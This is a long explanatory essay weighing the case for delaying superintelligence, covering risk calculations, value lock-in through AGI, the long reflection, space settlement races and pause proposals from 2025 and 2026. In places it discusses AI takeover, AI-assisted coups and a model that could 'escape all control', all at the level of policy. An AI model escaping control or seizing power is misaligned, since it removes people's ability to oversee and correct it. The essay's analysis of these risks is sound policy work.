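Tarsney deliberately chooses assumptions that are unfavourable to safety work. If everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, and $1 million would buy a reduction of two in 100 trillion. Each settled star would support 300 million people, and settlement would spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The table shows how much good the safety work would do under these assumptions for each unit of good from the health programmes.

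| Yearly rate of cancelling events | If people settle space | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |

Safety work does more good than the health programmes if r is below about one in 7,400 a year with space settlement, or one in 83 million without it. The numbers in the middle column rise steeply because a difference that lasts ten times as long also affects a civilisation that has spread through about a thousand times as much space, so its total value can grow about ten-thousandfold.

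Nobody knows the value of r, but Tarsney finds that even a small chance of a low r can favour safety work. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. Safety work then has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programmes. Tarsney acknowledges that this result may rely on minuscule chances of enormous benefits, which raises the worry about fanaticism again. He leans towards caring more about the next thousands or millions of years than about the next billions or trillions.

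### How long would the difference have to last?

Tarsney's conclusion does not apply directly to an AI takeover. His example is research on dangerous pathogens, and he counts the outcome as a success if the reachable universe contains an intelligent civilisation. An AI civilisation would meet that condition. For AI, the condition that has to last is something like control by people, or by successors with good values, and r for that condition might be much higher.

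But a worldwide delay could change the risk by far more than two in 100 trillion, so its effects would not have to last as long. In Barnett's example, 620 million people die during a ten-year delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point. If each of them would otherwise have lived for another 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, the delay loses about 870 billion years of life. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 80 million expected years of life for every year that the difference lasts. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if the difference lasted about 11,000 years, even if nobody ever left Earth. If each person who died lost only 40 years of life, about 300 years would be enough.

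These times assume that an AI civilisation would be worthless. If it were half as good as a human one, the times would double. They also assume that a delay would lower the risk by a percentage point, which Barnett disputes.

If people were certain to lose control within two or three centuries, Barnett would be right to reject the ten-year delay. Denkenberger also thinks humanity will probably lose control eventually, but replies that a probable loss is not enough for Barnett's argument. A 1 per cent chance of keeping control for a million years adds 10,000 expected years, which nearly reaches the break-even point by itself.

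People might be able to predict such broad outcomes even if they cannot predict details. Guthmann imagines someone five million years ago trying to predict how the arrival of humans would affect chimpanzees. The observer could not have guessed much about human history, but might have guessed that humans would become dominant and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. Grilo gives a reason for less confidence, suggesting that how far ahead people can predict depends more on how much the world changes than on how many years pass. If an intelligence explosion made the economy grow ten times as fast, forecasts that now work for a few decades might work for only a few years.

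### Making the future better as well as longer

Most of these calculations assume that a delay could mainly improve the chance of survival. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that making the future better can matter as much as making sure there is one. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill suggested that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

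MacAskill and Assadi reject Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In their counterexample, terrorists could soon have biological weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make civilisation more authoritarian and reduce its value by 5 per cent forever. If a future without the government is worth 100, the risk of extinction lowers its expected value to 99, whereas the government would lower it to 95. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it removes the risk of extinction. A delay in AI development that relied on a similar government could also reduce the risk of extinction but make the future worse in expectation.

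Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. This might be so if any decent civilisation would eventually discover what is good and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could discover what is good and ignore it, or deliberately avoid finding out. Another possible reason is that value has a ceiling, so that a happy world of a hundred billion people is nearly as good as a universe full of them, and most surviving civilisations would come close to the best. But suffering does not seem to have such a ceiling, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then fall anywhere from excellent to terrible.

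A third defence is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They point out that different groups might divide space between them and only some might choose the best use, so the total could still fall anywhere in the range.

MacAskill and Assadi also consider what would follow if only the end of civilisation had lasting effects. People who care about the long-term future would then stop working on AI alignment, because AI that killed everyone would continue the civilisation that humans started. This conclusion is close to Barnett's, but MacAskill and Assadi reject the premise because lock-in would also have lasting effects, and they think it is at least as likely as extinction this century.

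Tarsney is more doubtful because he suspects that reforms of institutions and values are easier to undo than the prevention of a catastrophe, and that people might make the same reforms later anyway. In his model, if r were ten times as high for a reform as for survival, the reform could lose up to 99.99 per cent of its long-term value, far more than choosing a slightly better reform could make up for.

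A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, argues that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. If the commenter is right, the rule would still mostly work in practice, though not in cases like the world government, where the permanent loss is only 5 per cent.

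MacAskill and Assadi's proposals include both kinds of delay. International agreements could postpone human-level AI to give people more time to deliberate. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space could postpone decisions that would otherwise follow soon after an intelligence explosion. On the impersonal view, either delay would be worthwhile if it led to even slightly better decisions and the improvement lasted.

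### What would each side have to show?

On the impersonal view, the benefit of delaying an intelligence explosion is the product of three quantities: how much the delay lowers the chance of a takeover, how likely the difference is to last, and how much worse an AI future would be. For a future of a million years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if this product is above one in 100,000.

Suppose the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, human control has a 10 per cent chance of lasting, and an AI future would be 80 per cent as good as a human one. Multiplying the one-point reduction, the 10 per cent chance and the 20 per cent difference in value gives one in 5,000, which is twenty times the minimum for the delay to be worthwhile. If the future would last only 10,000 years, the product would have to be above one in 1,000, so the same delay would not be worthwhile.

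Supporters of delay need some evidence for all three quantities, but none of them has to be large if the future is long. Barnett could defeat the argument by showing that any one of them is close enough to zero. Showing that all three are uncertain is not enough, because an uncertain quantity can still have a substantial expected value. The exception is the value of AI successors, where uncertainty could make the expected difference zero or even favour the AI.

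That question would be easier to study after an intelligence explosion, if people were still in control. Researchers could examine advanced AI minds directly, and if medicine had cured ageing, people would lose little by waiting centuries to decide whether to hand the future over to AI.

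## With so much time afterwards, what would still have to be decided early?

People could spend centuries deciding whether to hand the future over to AI, but only if nothing settled the question sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the transition would force a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "grand challenges". Even a civilisation with a million years ahead of it might therefore make its most important choices in the first ten.

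### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by estimating how much research effort would have to grow to make a century's worth of progress in a decade. Doubling the number of researchers does not double the rate of progress, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, they calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

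In the paper's conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers just as developers become unable to make training runs larger. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, a thousand times the requirement.

The allowance for experiments is a guess. If progress in a field depends on a series of trials that each take five years, extra thinking can speed it up only to a limited extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields need not hold back the others, and that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless governments or companies agree to slow down.

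"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

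The tenfold speed-up would matter only because human brains, elections and court cases would not speed up nearly as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second comparison, in which technology advances at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Decisions that would be hard to reverse

AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Today's dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would not need their support. AI well short of superintelligence might be enough for someone to seize power this way. That ruler would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

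Another is a race for resources in space. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so industry in space could eventually far outgrow industry on Earth. The first country to build it could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast with the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. They also consider whether the US could then keep rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the US to build the capability but hold back from using it.

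Societies would also have to decide how to treat digital minds, although nobody knows what makes a system conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to face conflicting incentives, because customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners will find it convenient if their AI systems deny having any interests. Without protection, digital minds could suffer on an enormous scale, as animals do in factory farms. But if every copy could vote, the minds that copied themselves fastest would control elections.

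### How values could last for millions of years

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and they have always failed. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such permanence possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They describe how an institution could store its values, keep its AI systems loyal to those values and defend itself.

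Written laws and scriptures can survive for thousands of years, but the people who wrote them die and cannot explain how to apply them to new problems. An institution could instead store minds, either artificial ones or detailed simulations of human brains, and consult them whenever a new question arose.

Copying errors would not be a serious obstacle. Suppose each copy of the data has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong when the institution checks it, and that errors in different copies are independent. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a mistake is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in 100 million. Storing the copies in different places protects against fires and earthquakes.

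It would be harder to stop the AI systems' goals from changing as they learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

1. The institution regularly resets its AI systems to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
2. For an important decision, it starts several fresh copies of the original mind, gives them the facts in different orders and compares their answers.
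3. Other AI systems supervise those that need to learn a lot for their work.
4. If an argument keeps changing the copies' values, the institution prevents anyone from studying it.

The last precaution means that even confused or cruel values could survive, because the institution could simply stop philosophical progress.

An institution with unrivalled military and economic power could also prevent rebellion. At the extreme, it would assign an AI to watch each person. By 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain. But the institution might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

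The table shows why the usual causes of political change might no longer apply.

| What has changed past regimes | Why it might stop mattering |
|---|---|
| Invasion and foreign influence | A single institution could govern the whole world |
| The ageing and death of leaders | AI systems do not age, and medicine might cure ageing in humans |
| New technologies that favour new values | At technological maturity, there would be few left to invent |
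| Rebellion by soldiers and officials | Loyal AI systems could do their jobs |

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology if necessary. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if aliens do not interfere.

An institution like the treaty-enforcing AI police that Shulman suggested could keep existential risk low for all that time, but its founders' values would control the whole period. If a civilisation lasted a million years and fixed its institutions in its first ten, that 0.001 per cent of its history would determine the rest.

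### How likely is lock-in?

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about whether lock-in is possible, not whether it will happen. It assumes that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose, which nobody yet knows how to do. It also acknowledges that it cannot rule out every way an AI's values might change, and that hacking might be especially dangerous in a highly centralised world. Perhaps hardly anyone would want to build an institution they could not change later.

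Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of that argument's weakest points. He called the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later supplied much of the missing detail, but they say little in their report about how likely lock-in is.

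Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that the argument relies on the great powers agreeing to set up a single dominant institution, which it considers utopian. This is a good objection to lock-in by treaty, but lock-in could happen in other ways. One country might become more powerful than all the others combined. Lock-in could even happen without unity, if independent groups left for different parts of space and could never coordinate again.

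Lock-in might also happen gradually. A government that was secure for the next thirty years could use that time to make itself secure for three hundred. If the chance of entering a state that nobody could leave were 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. Anyone who wants a long period of open-minded deliberation therefore has to explain what would prevent lock-in during that period.

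### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both proposed that humanity should take such a period before making irreversible choices. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, cites a description by the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, which suggests that people might spend tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value. They would do this before deciding, for example, whether to spread to the stars. In *The Precipice*, Ord makes it the second of three stages:

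1. Humanity reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low.
2. It takes time to reflect on what it wants, and avoids bold steps that it could not undo.
3. It sets out to achieve its potential.

MacAskill suggested in an interview that the reflection might last a million years, and said, "We’ve got a lot of time on our hands."

The proposal depends on little being lost through delay. On Ord's figures, a 10,000-year reflection would put only about 0.0002 per cent of the galaxies we could otherwise reach beyond our reach. If people would otherwise settle space with slightly worse values and never correct them, even a tiny improvement would outweigh that loss.

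Existential security has to come first because the risk of catastrophe during a long delay matters far more than the distant resources lost by waiting. If existential risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection would be about one in 80 million.

### Who would make everyone wait?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that a long reflection would need a world government. Ord hopes to achieve existential security with only a few binding international rules, such as those needed to stop one country from endangering everyone. Hanson replies that preventing all irreversible change is a much larger task. Many small choices about work, family and technology push society in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. A government would have to control ordinary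 life very closely to prevent such changes.

Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People would grow used to a static society and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going. Hanson sees "a very real possibility that this regime could continue forever", in which case the attempt to avoid lock-in would have caused it.

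Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raises similar concerns about authoritarian rule and doubts that people could solve moral philosophy by isolating it from the rest of life. Stocker also asks why people who had managed to cooperate on philosophy for 10,000 years would want to stop.

These objections are strongest against a period of reflection that freezes society. A narrower version would let people change their customs, laws and technologies, and forbid only a few actions, such as launching probes to other stars or setting up a government that nobody could remove. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But the narrower version would offer less protection, because society could still drift into values that it would have rejected at the start.

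#### The advantage of moving first

Even a narrow ban must apply to everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. The probes could carry the information and machinery to build a new civilisation at their destination. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, whoever arrives first might keep it indefinitely.

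A power that waits alone could lose far more than one whose rivals wait too. Suppose two powers plan to divide the reachable galaxies equally. If both wait a thousand years, each loses about 0.00002 per cent of its share. But if one sends its ships a year before the other, and the ships are equally fast, it could reach every galaxy first and leave its rival with nothing.

A later ship could still arrive first if it were faster. One that left a year late at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would overtake one travelling at 99 per cent after about 110 years. A short head start is therefore decisive only when the ships can't be improved much further. Still, a power that expects its rivals to launch has a strong reason to go first, even if every power would prefer to wait.

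### A way station instead of a long wait

MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one option among several. In his essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he recommends aiming for any society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, even if its members do not yet know what that future looks like. He compares such a society to a teenager who has not chosen a career but knows that a good education will keep many careers open.

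Such a society would have wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and ways to settle disputes without war. It would also encourage people to reflect on their values and organise debate so that better arguments tended to win. People would not all have to stop and do philosophy for 10,000 years. MacAskill contrasts aiming for such a society with designing a utopia, because past visions of utopia now look dreadful, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, because that gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

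In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), MacAskill compares the aim to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a way of making decisions and left later generations to make them. He also wants power to be widely distributed, because any single ruler would probably have mistaken values and would meet too little disagreement to correct them. For the same reason, he thinks a coalition of democracies would be a safer developer of superintelligence than any one country. If five democracies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about one in 3,000. The real chance would be higher, because the same AI technology could undermine all of them at once.

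This proposal avoids the most serious part of Hanson's objection because society would keep changing, but it still requires enforcement. *Viatopia* includes enough stability to stop people from easily overturning the society's basic structures, and an agreement to share power fails if one member can seize it all. Some lock-in may therefore be necessary to prevent worse lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people have approved, such as voting or moral reflection.

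### What cannot wait

Some of these problems can't be left to an aligned superintelligence, because some dangers will arrive before an AI that can deal with them, and some opportunities will disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that other problems can wait. There is little point in searching for drugs by hand for decades if AI will soon find them much faster, and most work on governing nanotechnology can probably come later too.

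Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources available after superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no such reason to share. Other measures take time. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and the politicians and executives in charge during an intelligence explosion may have taken up their posts years earlier.

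The table gives some of the decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare for now.

| Decision | Why it may be too late afterwards | Possible early step |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls automated armies | People who seize power are unlikely to return it | Design military AI to refuse to help with a coup |
| Who may use resources in the solar system | Early claims set precedents and create powerful owners | Require UN approval for claims |
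| Who may send missions to other stars | The first to arrive may be impossible to remove | Require broad international consent |
| How to treat digital minds | Companies may create vast numbers before any law protects them | Study which rights would help, and set minimum standards |

Early rules also risk lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on space by around 2027, and pointed out that the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years with practically no changes. A treaty written before people understand digital minds or space industry could preserve mistakes for just as long. Temporary rules would reduce this danger, as would rules that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

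People who disagree about when superintelligence should arrive should still want the preparations to be ready when it does. Someone who would gladly wait fifty years for safer superintelligence has reason to hurry over a treaty on space, because a rival may not wait. There is even less time to get the treaty signed for someone who wants superintelligence next year to save lives.

Extra time before an intelligence explosion is also more useful for this work than the same amount of time during it. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a treaty that took five years to negotiate would come into force after fifty years' worth of change. Before the explosion, the same negotiations would see only five years' worth. This favours slower progress during the transition, but not necessarily a later start. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that improving AI software sooner could leave less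 room for a sudden leap later, and so spread the same changes over more years.

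## Could a delay be carried out without making matters worse?

The calculations so far assume that someone can choose how long to delay. Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and that attempts to reach the ideal date could make the timing much worse. He describes three kinds of pause: one company holds back its own product, a government stops the companies in its own country, or many governments agree to a ban. A ban would require those governments to trust one another to stop.

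### A company that spends its lead

A developer that reaches dangerous capabilities first can stop and work on safety until a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself. If the danger is clear enough by then, the competitor might agree to stop too.

Such a pause can last only as long as the lead. Amodei writes that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Bostrom's model, the best pause for a finished system with a 20 per cent risk was about 16 months. A company with a lead of 3.6 months could pause for less than a quarter of that time. But Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest at the start, so even this short pause would cut the risk to about 14 per cent, achieving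 nearly two-thirds of the reduction from a full 16-month pause.

Competition discourages companies from stopping at all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories increasingly agree that AI may soon have to slow down, but none thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

Anthropic has taken small steps toward a delay on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model, meaning one more capable than any before it, to help develop later ones.

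#### Should a careful company race ahead first?

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a strategy called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reports that Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and the second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If both fail, Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the careful companies would build very powerful AI as early as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals overtook them.

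Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this plan is practically the same as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate. Both groups believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, so both conclude that they should build it first. A company that hurries to gain three months for safety work may also leave the world with less time overall, because, as Amodei admits, a company in the lead accelerates the whole field.

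In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a more limited kind of unilateral pause. A company would stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety work and existing products, and resume the research if its example did not persuade others to stop. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which would be much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. At worst, the company would lose its lead but stay in business.

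Irving doubts that it would be easier to get a company to promise to stop if its rivals do, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others would respond, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone, but adds that the two camps differ less in practice than they seem to.

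### Governments and treaties

A government can hold back every company in its territory, and for much longer than a company could restrain itself. The United States showed in 2026 that it could act quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Both measures restricted access to finished models, which is easier to verify than a halt to research.

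Bostrom thinks a national moratorium is more likely than a company's pause to last too long, especially if it results from a political movement that treats the idea of superintelligence as shameful. A government could instead permit development whenever a system meets certain safety standards. This might be better in theory, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could write sensible criteria precisely enough.

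An international ban could produce the longest delay. If it covered armed forces as well as companies, it would also prevent a government from stopping civilian research while continuing in secret. But if the ban were loosely enforced, development would continue in the least cooperative countries. Strict enforcement would leave nowhere to develop AI, so the ban could become permanent, and the body enforcing it might become the basis of a worldwide tyranny.

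Bostrom suggests that a smaller agreement might avoid some of this. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres were idle.

Many people doubt that such checks are possible, but Ord told Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that most of them have thought about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could confirm that they had been destroyed. Ord suggests that the two sides could destroy equal numbers of AI chips, inspect each other's sites or build chips that report their location. The bomber example is more encouraging for equipment that both sides can count than for chips that smugglers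 have already moved, and Ord acknowledges that nobody knows how many of those are in China.

A delay after an intelligence explosion would need enforcement too. If AI had made research ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to 30 months of ordinary progress. Its AI systems might do a great deal of safety research during those three months, but voters, courts and diplomats would still have only three months. No company's lead could last through a long reflection of thousands of years, so that kind of delay would depend entirely on agreement or on one dominant power.

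### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. A pause of a few weeks by one company would risk very few of them.

#### Bad timing

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A failed campaign for a pause may also discredit its supporters if no disaster follows.

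The one test of this came in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, as ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported. Developers carried on, and there was no catastrophe. Yet more than 50,000 people signed a letter against superintelligence in 2025, and employees and heads of the leading laboratories called for slower progress in 2026. The first campaign's failure evidently did not stop people from taking later warnings seriously.

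#### Work that moves elsewhere

During a delay, development might continue in secret or pass to less scrupulous companies and countries. Governments that had signed a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Ord accepts that an immediate agreement may be difficult but expects the prospects to improve. If progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible to the governments of the United States and China. Ord also thinks neither country could count on using superintelligence to disarm the other, which makes racing less attractive than its supporters claim. His argument depends on the warning signs coming early enough for diplomats to act on them.

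#### Military development

A moratorium that exempted national security would push AI research from companies into the armed forces. Bostrom thinks this could lead to more destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater danger of AI-assisted coups and perhaps less competent alignment work. Campaigners could also unintentionally make the race worse, since generals who hear that AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity may decide they need it.

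#### Hardware and algorithms that pile up

If only the training of new models stops, chips and algorithms may keep improving. Developers could then make a sudden leap when the pause ends, without a chance to learn from the systems in between. The size of the leap depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse gave for running AI models. A 90-day pause would end with about a quarter more computing power than it began with, and a five-year pause with nearly 100 times as much.

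Ord agrees that a moratorium could leave many companies waiting just below the limit, ready to race. But a long moratorium might discourage investors from paying for chips that nobody could use. If chips still accumulated, governments could restrict the few companies that make the machines needed to produce them.

#### A pause that never ends

Governments might extend a short moratorium again and again. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but, at each moment, prefers to wait a little longer. This could happen even if every decision-maker were consistent. One in good health may sensibly want to wait a few decades, and by then someone else in good health may have taken over. Competition would usually prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single body with wide discretion.

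On the impersonal view, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh its benefits. If a pause would raise the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, it is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 1.1 per cent. If it would raise the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent, the limit is one in three. These limits apply if a world without superintelligence is a total loss, and anyone who thinks that humanity could flourish without it can accept a higher chance of permanence. A ban that ended after two centuries would lose very little compared with a permanent one, apart from the background risk during those centuries.

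Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because it would make development harder to resume. Development restarts automatically after a pause, but a moratorium stays in place until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. Ord thinks this is right because nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the legitimate authority to create it. Ord says supporters of eugenics around 1900 would have been astonished that people later learned to alter human genes and mostly chose not to create "superior" humans. This is good evidence that moral norms can hold back a technology for decades, but it is less comforting to someone who fears permanent bans, because such norms have no expiry date.

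#### Wider political harm

A pause could also cause a recession, in which people fight harder over limited resources. Badly written rules could burden researchers with paperwork without reducing the danger. Some campaigners for a pause might turn to violence, and AI companies might react to the campaign by excluding researchers who warn about risk. Bostrom adds that even an unsuccessful campaign could do some good if governments and companies funded more safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

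### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares want the longest delay. They propose an open-ended international treaty against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the transition.

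In its 2025 open letter, the Future of Life Institute also called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the 2023 letter, this one sets conditions for ending the delay instead of a number of months. AI Safety Newsletter reported that it had 50,000 signatures.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends on a joint system of AI regulation. Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but slowly. A co-author told Axios that the companies would share everything except the trained models so that outsiders could check their work. Less unused computing power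 would accumulate than under a complete halt, and no single project would have all the power. The plan would also require more trust or inspection than the two governments have ever had over AI.

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools to control the pace of AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, emphasises that this is a request to prepare for later coordination. People can therefore sign it whether or not they think AI development should slow down.

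Amodei's plan concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Under his proposed law, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes this proposal and complains that Anthropic will not adopt even this wait until its competitors do.

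| Proposal | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No limit | Nothing fixed in advance |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2025 | No limit | Scientific agreement and public support |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | About 10 years | Gradual development until superintelligence in 2040 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None yet | Not specified |
| Irving, November 2026 | Not fixed | Other companies' failure to pause |
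| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | Automatic, unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's own wait, November 2026 | 14 days per model | Automatic |

Any of these plans would need a way to check that companies were complying. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun doing this, and a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

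#### The opposition

Amodei acknowledges that some critics accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture" when it argues for AI regulation, meaning that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The charge is plausible for costly audits and risk assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing for Amodei's proposed waiting period, because that would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, and the leading companies are the most likely to build those.

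Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised Plan A because they do not believe superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But the earlier calculations show that a delay can be worthwhile even if that outcome is far from certain.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They recommend reforming institutions and describe society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover, as the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

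Resilience has an advantage over every proposal in the table because it doesn't depend on rivals agreeing to stop. Better protection against cyberattacks and epidemics would be useful whether superintelligence came in 2030, in 2040 or never. But it would do much less against an AI that could defeat all human defences, the possibility that most worries supporters of a ban. Resilience also takes time to build, so people who favour it may have a reason to want slower progress too.

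### Are the proposed delays long enough?

Häggström imagines that Anthropic's models go through six more generations before one can escape all control. If all progress stopped for 14 days after each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Pauses of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working during each wait with the help of older models. Häggström also suspects that six generations may be far too many.

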